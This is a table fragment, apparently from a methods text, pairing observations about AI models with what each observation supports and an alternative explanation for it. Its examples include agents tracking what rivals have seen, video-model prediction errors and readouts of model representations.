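| A game agent shows the interaction between a blocked view and a moved object in new conditions | It tracks what rivals have seen in those conditions | It tracks out-of-date records of any kind |
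| A video model's error is larger when an action does not fit what the person saw | Its predictions depend on what the person saw | The films differ in some other visible way |
| A prover solves a belief puzzle | It can apply the rules of belief in the axioms | The people who wrote the axioms supplied all the social knowledge |
| An agent matches human moves better than equally strong self-play programs | It has learned human habits of play | It has trained on some of the test games |
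| A readout of a scientific model predicts income in new regions better than one fitted to an untrained copy | Training made information related to income easier to extract | The model represents buildings and land use, and the readout supplies the link to income |
| A model compresses English much less well after the tester permutes the letters | It probably trained on English | It learned spelling but little about people |
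| Forecasts of replies to randomly assigned moves beat both simpler forecasts | The agent's internal activity helps to predict people's next replies to those moves | It represents how difficult a position is for any player |
| The model fails, but the control trained on human data passes | The model did not show this knowledge through this readout | It has the knowledge but does not use it here |
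| The control trained on human data also fails | None | The items, readout or sample could not detect the knowledge |
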